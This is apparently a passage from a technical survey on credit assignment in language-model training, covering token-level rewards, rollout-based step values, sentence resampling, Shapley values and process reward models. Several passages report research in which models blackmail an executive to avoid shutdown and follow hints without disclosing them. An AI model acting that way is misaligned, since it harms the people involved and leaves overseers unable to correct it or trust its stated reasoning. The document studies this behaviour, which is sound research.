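When several rewards apply to the same response, training can even reinforce the part that caused a failure. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three rewards to train models to write database queries: one for the required format, one for a query that runs, and one for a query that returns the right result. In one of their examples, the query was wrong only because it selected the wrong column. The standard method spread the penalty for the wrong result over the whole response, but credit from the other rewards outweighed it, so every part of the query received credit, including the wrong column.

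Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response gets +0.5 for its format, +0.4 because its query runs and −0.6 because the result is wrong. Every token then gets the sum, +0.3, including the tokens that name the wrong column. Training on this response makes that column more likely, though other samples may correct the mistake.

Zhai and colleagues gave more of each reward to the tokens whose predictions changed most when the model's input included the information behind that reward, such as the correct query. Average accuracy over six test sets rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, shuffling the token weights within each response reduced accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain depended on giving credit to the right tokens.

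Spreading the credit evenly sometimes slowed learning more than it reduced final accuracy. In a separate task, a model had to call software tools in a required format. After ten training steps, it used the right format in 97% of test cases with targeted credit and in 2% when the same rewards were spread evenly. The two methods had similar overall accuracy by the end of training.

### The case for shared credit

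Shared credit is unbiased under the conditions of the policy gradient theorem, and more precise credit can take a lot of compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems to compare shared credit with a method that estimates each segment's value by sampling completions from several points in a response.

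| What the two methods had in common | Accuracy with segment-level credit, compared with shared credit |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

The extra completions used 91% of the generated tokens, so the same token budget allowed only 50 updates with segment-level credit, compared with 584 with shared credit. Zhai and colleagues' method adds much less overhead, making each training step only 10% to 20% longer, but it requires information about the source of each reward, which a score alone doesn't provide.

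Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy preference into token rewards can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence.

Training is also useful because some of its effects spread to other responses. A developer who rewards one clear explanation wants the model to write other clear explanations too. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO update on one pair of responses also made responses similar to the preferred one more likely and had little effect on unrelated ones. Across many pairs, the same kind of spread caused interference that could make preferred responses less likely.

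### Telling harmful spread from useful spread

We can test whether spread is harmful by reducing it and seeing what gets worse. *TD-DPO* (2026) reports such a test for a model trained to discuss autism interventions without simply agreeing with the user. Turning off updates on tokens shared by the preferred and rejected responses lowered the model's score on a sycophancy test from 92.31 to 87.91 and made its responses longer and more repetitive. In this case, at least some of the spread was useful, even though the shared tokens could not by themselves explain the preference.

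If a sound step loses probability when training samples few responses per question but not when it samples many, the loss was probably noise. If the loss persists with many responses, the step may lower the score under the current policy, or the cause may be an overlap with other text. Estimating the step's advantage from fresh completions can help distinguish these explanations.

To study spillover into reasoning, researchers need to measure the model's behavior separately from its description of that behavior. Drori and colleagues could do this in the hint task because they had chosen the correct answers at random. A model that kept giving those answers must have been using the hint, even if its reasoning didn't mention it. If the penalty had also stopped the model from using the hint, accuracy would have fallen, and the missing mentions would not have been a sign of hidden behavior.

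In preference training, a widening gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses is not enough to show that training is working, because the preferred response can become less likely even as the gap grows. Developers should also track the preferred response's probability and sample new responses to see what has replaced it. If the model now writes equally good paraphrases, the drop in probability may not matter. But if only a few responses are correct, as in a mathematics problem, Razin and colleagues note that almost any shift away from the preferred response is catastrophic.

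## Can changing part of a response show what that part contributed?

The response about biscuits failed its check because it ended with a baking temperature. If we delete that sentence, leave the other three unchanged and run the checker again, the response passes, so the deleted sentence must have caused the failure. Stored scores alone could not establish this, because responses that differ in one sentence usually differ in others too.

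The advantage of experiments is clearest when something outside the text affects the outcome. Suppose an AI agent looks after a server that hangs half the time. The agent can see whether the server has hung, but its log doesn't record this. The agent restarts the server only when it has hung, and the server always ends up working. Two different situations would produce identical logs. In the first, a restart always works and a hung server never recovers by itself, so restarting every time would succeed 50 percentage points more often than never restarting. In the second, a hung server recovers by itself and a restart breaks a healthy one, so restarting every time would succeed 50 points less often. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove that text logs sometimes can't show even whether an action helps or hurts. To find out, someone has to put the server back into the same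 state and try the other action.

Zhang also says that both versions in such a comparison must start from the same state, and that the same rules must govern how the response continues and how it is scored. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the part's effect relative to a stated replacement.

The experimenter still has to decide what happens to the rest of the response. Suppose we change the second line of the biscuit arithmetic to "24 × 25 = 500". If we keep everything after it fixed, we learn how the change affects the judge's verdict. If we have the model write the rest again, we learn how the change affects its chances of success, given that it may correct the mistake.

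### Completions from successive prefixes

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the second approach to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human annotators. They cut a solution after its first step, had a language model write eight endings, and used a program to check each final answer. They repeated this after each later step. The soft label for a step is the share of endings that reached the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise. They labeled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on the hard labels.

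The hard label depends heavily on the number of endings. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time after a given step, the chance that at least one of eight endings is right is 34%. With 100 endings, the chance is over 99% for the same step.

Both labels also describe everything written so far, not just the latest step. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) illustrates the procedure with a small arithmetic task in which x is 51,290 and y is 90,718.

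| Step | The model's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 153,770 | 153,870 |
| 2y | 181,436 | 181,436 |
| 3x + 2y | 335,206 | 335,306 |

Only the first step contains a new mistake. The second is right, and the third correctly adds two numbers, one of which is wrong. But every completion after the second step starts from text that contains the wrong value of 3x. Unless the completer corrects that value, the second step will get a low label because of the mistake in the first.

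*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by estimating a step's advantage as the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. If the rate is 80% before the first step, 10% after it and still 10% after the second, the first step gets an advantage of −0.7 and the second gets 0.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used these estimates to train models on mathematics problems. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, instead trains a second network to predict the final score from unfinished text. They found that this network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps. Estimates from completions give an unbiased policy gradient even with only one completion. In their experiments, this method matched the alternatives' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Singh and colleagues later found that the benefit of the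 extra completions did not justify the added computation, which shows that the method's advantage depends on the training setup.

Most steps had little or no advantage. In one example, a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always solved the problem from there.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for individual tokens that sharply change the chance of success. In one example, GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving a problem. The developers sampled 529 completions after every token and marked the tokens that changed the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. These were not simply the tokens the model had been unlikely to write. The developers used the search to build pairs for preference training.

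Testing every token takes a lot of computation. Comparing the success rates at the two ends of a passage, and dividing the passage only if they differ, takes less. Like the halving search in group testing, this method can miss things. If the success rate rises and falls by the same amount within a passage, the two ends match and the passage is not divided.

### Resampling a single sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied how individual sentences affect the answers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. For each sentence in these solutions, they sampled 100 completions that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They compared the final answers from the two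 sets.

Often the model simply wrote the same thing again in different words. The researchers therefore counted only completions in which the new sentence had a different meaning, as measured by a separate language model. This makes the result larger than an advantage. If the model would have written a sentence with the same meaning with probability p, then

advantage = (1 − p) × (success rate with the sentence − success rate without it)

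because the success rate before the sentence is already an average of the two cases. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time with some sentence and 40% without it, and would write it 80% of the time anyway. The sentence makes a difference of 50 points, but its advantage is only 10.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 needs only three bits. The expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the useful calculation. Across the 20 solutions, calculations ranked as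 most important under the older method, while planning and sentences that express doubt or change course ranked highest under resampling.

Removing a sentence does not always remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed any later sentence that repeated the idea and resampled from that point, continuing until the idea no longer came back. They then compared the original only with completions in which the idea never returned.

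They applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers do not take this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because the models' internal processes may differ from what they write.

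Keeping only completions in which an idea never returns also weakens the comparison. A model that drops blackmail for some other reason may be less likely to mention the affair again, so these completions could differ from the rest in more than the missing idea.

Resampling can correct the serious error of assuming that a sentence caused an outcome because the two occur together. When Macar and colleagues studied how a model screened job applicants, responses that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time. Resampling showed that the sentence itself had a tiny effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

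### How many completions does a small effect need?

Suppose a step raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. A standard formula gives the number of completions needed with the step and again without it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constants limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

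| Success rates compared | Completions needed for each |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |

With eight completions at each position, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so a step with no effect could easily appear to have a large one. With 529 completions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the 20-point jumps in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* are unlikely to be due to chance.

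Testing many parts requires still more data. The solutions in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences. If none of them mattered, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still flag about seven. Detecting a 5-point effect while keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% takes about 3,900 completions at each sentence, or roughly 560,000 for an average solution.

Estimating an average effect over many similar sentences takes much less computation, because the estimate for each sentence can be rough. In the study of job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 responses for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. In one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by 4.9 percentage points. As in Goodman's regression, this is an average for a kind of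 sentence, and individual sentences may have had larger, smaller or opposite effects. But it doesn't require the constancy assumption, because the researchers compared completions with and without each sentence from the same starting text.

### The same token under different policies

In the two-token language, "aa" scores 1 and every other response scores 0. Each token has a definite advantage once we specify a policy, although the scores alone do not determine how to divide the point between the two a's. The table assumes that the policy starts with "a" half the time.

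| Chance of a second a after the first | Advantage of the first a | Advantage of the second a |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

In the middle row, the policy is equally likely to pick a or b at each step. Its average score is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after the first a and 1 after the second, so the two tokens have advantages of 0.25 and 0.5. In the last row, the policy always picks a after the first a, so success is already guaranteed and the second a has an advantage of zero. The second a is still necessary, because replacing it with b would reduce the score to 0.

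We can measure a token's effect only under a particular policy. Training changes the policy, so a step worth reinforcing at the start may have no advantage later because the model always takes it by then.

For the same reason, a token that the model almost always writes cannot have a large advantage or disadvantage. If responses score 0 or 1, the size of the advantage is at most 1 minus the token's probability. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of tokens that trigger failures in mathematical solutions, includes a type that the models chose with 99.9% probability on average. Under ordinary sampling, writing such a token can change the success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. We could learn more by forcing the model to write a different token, although it would almost never do so on its own. Training against these tokens changed their probability by at most 0.24 percentage points.

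### Why any policy's advantages can guide training

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy are a valid process reward. A developer can measure these advantages with one policy, even a bad one, and use them to train another. The policy that earns the most total advantage also has the highest average score.

For text, the reason is simple. Let V be the average score when the measuring policy writes the rest. Each step's advantage is V after the step minus V before it. When we add up the advantages in a response, all the values in between cancel, which leaves

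total advantage = score of the response − V at the prompt

V at the prompt is the same for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is best. This is potential-based reward shaping, with V as the potential.

Without the subtraction, the guarantee fails. Wang and colleagues' soft labels estimate the value of V after a step, called a Q-value. Jia and colleagues give an example in which Q-values lead to the wrong choice. In the first step, a policy goes left or right and earns nothing, and in the second it chooses between two options. The measuring policy goes left and always picks the worse option.

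| Path | True score | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Right, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

The advantages add up to the true scores, because V is 0 at the start. The Q-values count part of the reward on the right twice, so a model trained on them would go right and score 2/3 instead of 1.

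This shows that Q-values can mislead, but not that they usually do. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward after every step, using a process reward model trained on their hard labels. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on school-level word problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder problems. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

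The theorem also doesn't justify treating an advantage as a measure of a step's quality. Every row of the table for the two-token language is a valid process reward, yet the second "a" gets 0.9 in one row and 0 in another. A developer can use any row to train a model toward "aa", but no row is the correct way to divide the point.

### Errors that the model repairs

Suppose two models continue the biscuit solution after the false line "24 × 25 = 500". The weaker one uses the result and reaches the right answer 5% of the time. The stronger one usually checks the multiplication and reaches the right answer 90% of the time. If both succeed 95% of the time after the correct line, the error lowers the weaker model's success rate by 90 percentage points and the stronger model's by 5.

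Both measurements are accurate, since the error does little harm when a strong model writes the rest. So completions cannot test whether a step is true. With the stronger model as completer, the false line would almost certainly get a hard label of 1, because it gets a 0 only if all eight endings fail.

A weaker completer would repair fewer errors, but it would also fail after some correct steps. For example, a clever substitution may be the best way to solve a problem but still get a low label because the completer can't continue from it. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the completer can be a different model from the one that wrote the solution, so the labels may reflect the completer's abilities more than the writer's.

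If we introduce an error into one line of a response and leave the later text unchanged, the model has no chance to correct the error. But the later text may contradict the altered line, and a judge who notices may penalize the contradiction instead of the error.

### When two parts are each enough

Suppose a medical answer contains an invented reference and a wrong dose, and the judge fails any answer with either flaw. If we remove only one flaw, the answer still fails because of the other. Tested one at a time, both flaws therefore seem to have no effect, although together they are the only reason the answer fails. Bogdan and colleagues mention this problem, known as overdetermination, as a limitation of their method.

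The story about Anna has the opposite problem. It fails because one sentence calls her an only child and another mentions her brother. Removing either sentence makes the story pass, so each seems responsible for the entire failure, and their separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

| | Invented reference and wrong dose | Contradiction about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the first part | Still fails | Passes |
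| Removing the second part | Still fails | Passes |
| Removing both | Passes | Passes |
| Shapley value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values make the parts' contributions add up to the total by averaging what each part adds to the failure over every order in which the parts could be put back. The failure is caused by whichever flaw is put back first in the medical answer, and by whichever sentence is put back second in the story. Each part causes the failure in half of the orders, so it gets half the blame.

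Shapley proved that this is the only method with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total effect, parts that play the same role get equal shares, a part that never makes a difference gets nothing, and if we add two scores together, each part's share of the sum is the sum of its shares. These are reasonable requirements for dividing credit, but someone who wants to repair a response needs other information. For example, the Shapley values are the same in both columns, but the medical answer needs two corrections and the story needs only one.

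The shares also depend on how we divide the text. Suppose the story has a second flaw, a sentence that breaks off halfway, and the judge fails any version with either flaw. If we treat the two sentences about Anna as one passage, the passage and the broken sentence each get half the blame. If we count them separately, the broken sentence gets 2/3 and each sentence about Anna gets 1/6.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of parts, or about a million versions of a 20-sentence response. Researchers can estimate the values by sampling random orders in which to add the parts, but many of the resulting versions are still fragments that no model would write and no judge would normally see.

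### Edits that the model would not have written

Unnatural text can distort an experiment's result. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or different responses. These insertions had little effect on the final decision. The researchers also sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

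A model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its line of thought. After someone inserted a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model continued with its plan. Sentences sampled from the model fit the context better, but they may also be more specific, so any difference in their effect may not be due to fit alone. For example, "However, that's speculative" challenges a particular idea, while a general expression of doubt could refer to anything.

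In mathematics, handwritten insertions affected the model more often than insertions sampled from the model, perhaps because a false number in a calculation is hard to ignore wherever it comes from. The model was unaffected by 9% of the handwritten insertions and 32% of the sampled ones. In the blackmail scenario, it was unaffected by 25% of the handwritten insertions and 11% of the sampled ones. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that natural-sounding edits always have the larger effect.

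The smallest edits change one word or number and keep the sentence grammatical. For example, changing "180 °C" to "a medium oven" removes the number that misled the checker but keeps the advice complete. It also shows that the number caused the failure, whereas deleting the whole sentence would not.

### Changing the prompt instead of the response

Experimenters can also keep the text and change what comes before it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 responses in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 endings, repeating this with one more sentence of the reasoning each time.

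The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was copied. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Someone who tested these sentences one by one might conclude that none of them mattered.

Zhai and colleagues' method for database queries gives each reward mainly to the tokens relevant to it. To find those tokens, they run the model over a finished response twice, without generating new text. One prompt contains the information behind all the rewards, and the other omits the information behind one of them. They then compare the next-token probabilities from the two runs at each position. A large difference marks the token as relevant to the missing information.

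They checked this on instructions such as "end with this phrase", where the relevant part of the response is known. For one model, the final phrase made up 4% of the tokens and accounted for 40% of the total difference. For an instruction to use a certain number of bullet points, the differences were no more concentrated than expected by chance, because the bullet points made up most of the response. When the model broke an instruction, the largest differences appeared where the missing text should have been, such as at the first word of a response that lacked quotation marks.

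This method takes less compute than sampling completions, but it measures how much the model's predictions depend on some information, not whether changing a token would change the verdict. A token could be easy to predict from a reference answer and still not affect the score. The method also needs information that can be written into a prompt, and Zhai and colleagues note that some rewards, such as a reward for length, don't provide any.

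### Numerical noise in replays

Methods that continue a response from the middle usually feed the earlier text back into the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues assume that this returns the model to the state it was in when it wrote the text. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, shows that it does so only approximately. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens. Feeding the text back in recalculates them, often adding numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs slightly. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the completion may then differ.

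Matteson tested three models on school-level mathematics problems, at points where the model's two leading candidates for the next token were close in probability. The experiment compared the token the model had written with its strongest competitor, using four completions for each in the main test. Matteson ran every comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored state and once after feeding the text back into the model.

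The main test used two runs from the stored state and one after re-feeding. The percentages here cover only cases where at least one of the three runs showed an effect. The two stored-state runs differed on whether a token's effect was positive, negative or zero in 15% of these cases, and the re-fed run differed from the first run in 34%. Across six setups, re-feeding raised the rate of differing results by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the effect switched between positive and negative in at most 6% of cases.

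The errors had no clear direction, so they largely cancel in averages over many tokens, including those that Kazemnejad and colleagues use for training. The errors matter more for lists of important tokens. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 50 points in either direction. Of the tokens selected in either the first stored-state run or the re-fed run, 68% were selected in both. Between the two stored-state runs, the overlap was 84%.

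Software that always adds numbers in the same order removed the problem, and all three runs in a test with 395 tokens gave identical results. Matteson recommends either using this software or resuming from the stored state, and repeating the measurement in both cases to see how much it varies. The software makes a result repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. With four completions for each token and success rates near 50%, the estimated effect still has a standard error of about 35 percentage points, so a different set of random seeds could easily give a different result.

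## How well do methods given only whole-response labels locate the faulty part?

Completions and edits provide new evidence about a part of a response. A model trained only on verdicts must assess a response without such evidence, but it may have learned to recognize mistakes from verdicts on thousands of other responses. Researchers can test this on responses in which people have marked the mistakes. Most of these tests use mathematics, where experts can usually agree on which step is wrong.

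### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. One version imitated worked solutions. The other started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the first version and 23.5% for the second. But among solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's.

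The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The figures are 4.8% and 7.9% if we count only errors that both annotators marked, and 18.0% and 31.7% if we count errors that at least one marked. One of the flawed solutions was for a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct two-day total of 12.

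Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model by copying each solution's verdict onto all its steps. On 162 test solutions, the model's predictions matched the copied labels for 77% of the steps and people's judgments for 85%. They suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers.

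*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used harder problems and far more human labels. For each problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with a process reward model and 72.4% with an outcome reward model. The most common answer among the solutions was right 69.6% of the time.

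The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only information they added to a whole-solution label was the location of that mistake, if there was one. Reward models trained on the step labels were better at picking correct solutions at every amount of data, so knowing the location helped. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because the earlier study had few step labels.

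### A direct test of location

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the mistake in a solution, an ability that picking good solutions doesn't require. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to mathematical olympiads. A method must identify the first wrong step or declare that every step is correct. Later steps don't count because it is debatable whether a step that builds on a mistake is correct.

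Three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked each solution. If they did not all agree, up to two more marked it, and the researchers dropped it if no three judgments matched. They dropped about 30% of the solutions.

The score combines two percentages. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the method names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it clears. Then

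F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A method that approves every solution finds none of the first errors (a = 0) and approves all of the sound solutions (b = 100), so its F1 is 0. A method that finds 30% of the first errors and approves 86% of the sound solutions has an F1 of about 44.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. Labeling the reasoning correct whenever the answer is right would therefore mislabel more than half of those Omni-MATH solutions.

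The test is much stricter than the agreement measure that Uesato and colleagues reported. Suppose a model judges each step correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. To accept a correct nine-step solution, it must be right nine times in a row, which happens 23% of the time. To find a first error in step 5, it must be right five times in a row, which happens 44% of the time. Its F1 would be about 30. A real model's mistakes aren't independent, but it can still judge most steps correctly and often miss the first error.

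### Choosing a solution and finding the mistake

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step labels. One set came from people, another from a larger language model that judged each step, and the third from rollouts, which involve sampling completions after each step and checking whether any reached the right answer. They then tested each reward model on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions.

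| Source of the step labels | Labeled solutions or samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Larger language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2%, better than all three. In the F1 column, human labels lead rollout labels by 16 points with less than a third of the data, an advantage that the picks alone don't show.

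On flawed solutions to olympiad problems, the model trained on rollout labels located the faulty step 12.7% of the time. The solutions averaged 8.9 steps, so picking one at random would have been right at least 11% of the time.

A reward model's score on the best-of-eight test may not match its ability to find faulty steps. It could pick solutions perfectly by checking only their final answers, without being able to identify errors in the steps. A model that is good at finding errors can also lose points on the test if it rejects a solution with flawed reasoning and a right answer in favor of one with cleaner reasoning and a small slip at the end that makes the answer wrong.

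Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, feeding it the solution one step at a time so that it would judge steps. It picked responses well, with 68.9% right answers, but its F1 for locating errors was only 38.9. Their own process reward model of the same size had 69.3% right answers and an F1 of 78.3. They had trained it on steps where the rollouts and the larger language model agreed about the location of the error.

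The implicit process reward model, which computes step rewards from log-probability ratios, shows the same split. Yuan and colleagues trained one on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, labelled only by their final answers. They then tested how often it picked a correct solution from 4, 16 or 64 written by three different models. The best version did so 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for a reward model trained on rollout labels. Further training on step labels didn't improve it, though those labels came from rollouts and were noisy.

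These results concern picking among responses, though they are often taken as evidence that response labels alone are enough to learn step rewards. On ProcessBench, two models built with this method had F1 scores of about 31. In more than 40% of responses, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models behave more like outcome reward models.

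Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are especially hard for methods trained on verdicts, because their verdicts are positive. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The two implicit models found the first error in about 20% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on human labels found it in 28%. A model trained on an older public set of rollout labels found it in 1%. Step labels therefore don't guarantee that a model will find errors if the labels depend on whether the final answer was right.

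### Copying the verdict onto every step

Copying the whole response's label onto every step, as developers do for outcome reward models, can create many false labels. If a ten-step solution has one faulty step and a wrong answer, nine of the ten copied labels are false.

There are fewer false labels if a label means "the solution is correct so far", as it does in many process reward models. The faulty step and every step after it are then correctly labeled wrong, so the only false labels are on the steps before the fault, which is seven steps if the fault is in step 8 and one if it is in step 2.

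Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, start from exactly these copied labels and try to limit the damage. Their model gives three probabilities for each step, for right, wrong and a "buffer" that stands for uncertainty. The three add up to 1. When the copied label is "wrong", the penalty in training is

−log( P(wrong) + s · P(buffer) )

where s is a random switch that equals 1 with probability P(buffer) and 0 otherwise. For the label "right", P(right) takes the place of P(wrong).

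A sound step in a solution with a wrong answer gets the copied label "wrong". If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to "wrong", 0.2 to "right" and 0.7 to the buffer, the penalty is 0.22 when the switch is on and 2.30 when it is off, for an average of 0.85. Without the buffer, the penalty would always be 2.30. The buffer therefore reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a doubtful label. The switch has to be random because otherwise the model could put all its probability on the buffer and avoid any penalty without learning anything.

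The last step gets no buffer and extra weight, since its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer.

Although its training labels are often false, FreePRM reached an average F1 of 53.0 when trained on all the data. A model trained on rollout labels for the same problems scored 28.9, and one trained on human labels scored 56.5. On Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems, FreePRM found the first error in 27.7% of flawed solutions, close to the 29.8% found by the model trained on human labels. However, it wrongly reported an error in 27.4% of sound solutions, about twice the other model's rate.

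Some of the details are less reassuring. Sun and colleagues tested the parts of the method with a fifth of the data.

| Version | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| No random switch, no emphasis on the last step | 28.5 |
| Random switch only | 34.3 |
| Random switch, last step weighted 3 times | 49.1 |
| Random switch, last step weighted 5 times | 35.9 |
| Random switch, last step weighted 7 times | 31.4 |

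Most of the improvement came from the weight on the last step, and raising that weight from 3 to 5 nearly eliminated the improvement. More data didn't reliably help. F1 was 49.1 with 20% of the data, 41.7 with 40% and 53.0 with all of it. Although the method trains without step labels, a developer would need some to choose settings such as this weight.

Tests of methods given only whole-response labels often use some labels of parts as well. A reward model outputs numbers, and someone has to decide how low a number must be to count as an error. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the same procedure and also uses that part to choose, for each model, how to turn its scores into step scores, for example by taking the change in the score from the end of one step to the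 end of the next. A few hundred solutions with labeled parts are enough for these choices.

### The strongest results of 2026

*SPRM* (late 2026) compared different kinds of labels on the same underlying model. Copying the final verdict onto every step gave an F1 of 29.5, rollout labels gave 34.9, human labels 47.9, and step labels from a large language model 57.0. The paper's own method, which also uses only final verdicts, reached 58.5 with 20,000 solutions. It calculates each step's marginal contribution to the outcome, an idea from cooperative game theory.

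Whether verdicts or human labels work better depends on the model and the data, since Zhang and colleagues got 56.5 from human labels with a different setup. The comparison between the two methods that use verdicts is more informative. Their scores differed by 29 points because they spread a verdict over the steps differently.

The other study, by Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, spreads the verdict by means of an explicit aggregation rule. At any point, a solution is either valid or contains an error that nothing has yet corrected. Each step has a probability of breaking a valid solution and a probability of repairing a broken one. If v is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, then

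probability that it is valid after the step = v · (1 − break) + (1 − v) · repair

Suppose v is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of a repair. Validity falls to 0.19. If the following step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.5, validity rises to 0.58. If repairs were impossible, the solution would be valid only if no step had broken it, which is the probabilistic form of the rule "bad if any part is bad".

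The verdict applies only to the state after the last step. When the answer is wrong, training has to make the final state less valid, which it can do by raising the break probability of any step that matters for that state. The choice of step has to come from what the model has learned from other solutions.

| Labels and method, same underlying model | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of N |
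|---|---|---|
| Verdict copied onto every step | 37.6 | 73.9% |
| Human step labels, each step judged separately | 56.6 | 69.1% |
| Break and repair, verdicts only | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| Break and repair, step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| Break and repair, both kinds of labels | 65.8 | 74.4% |

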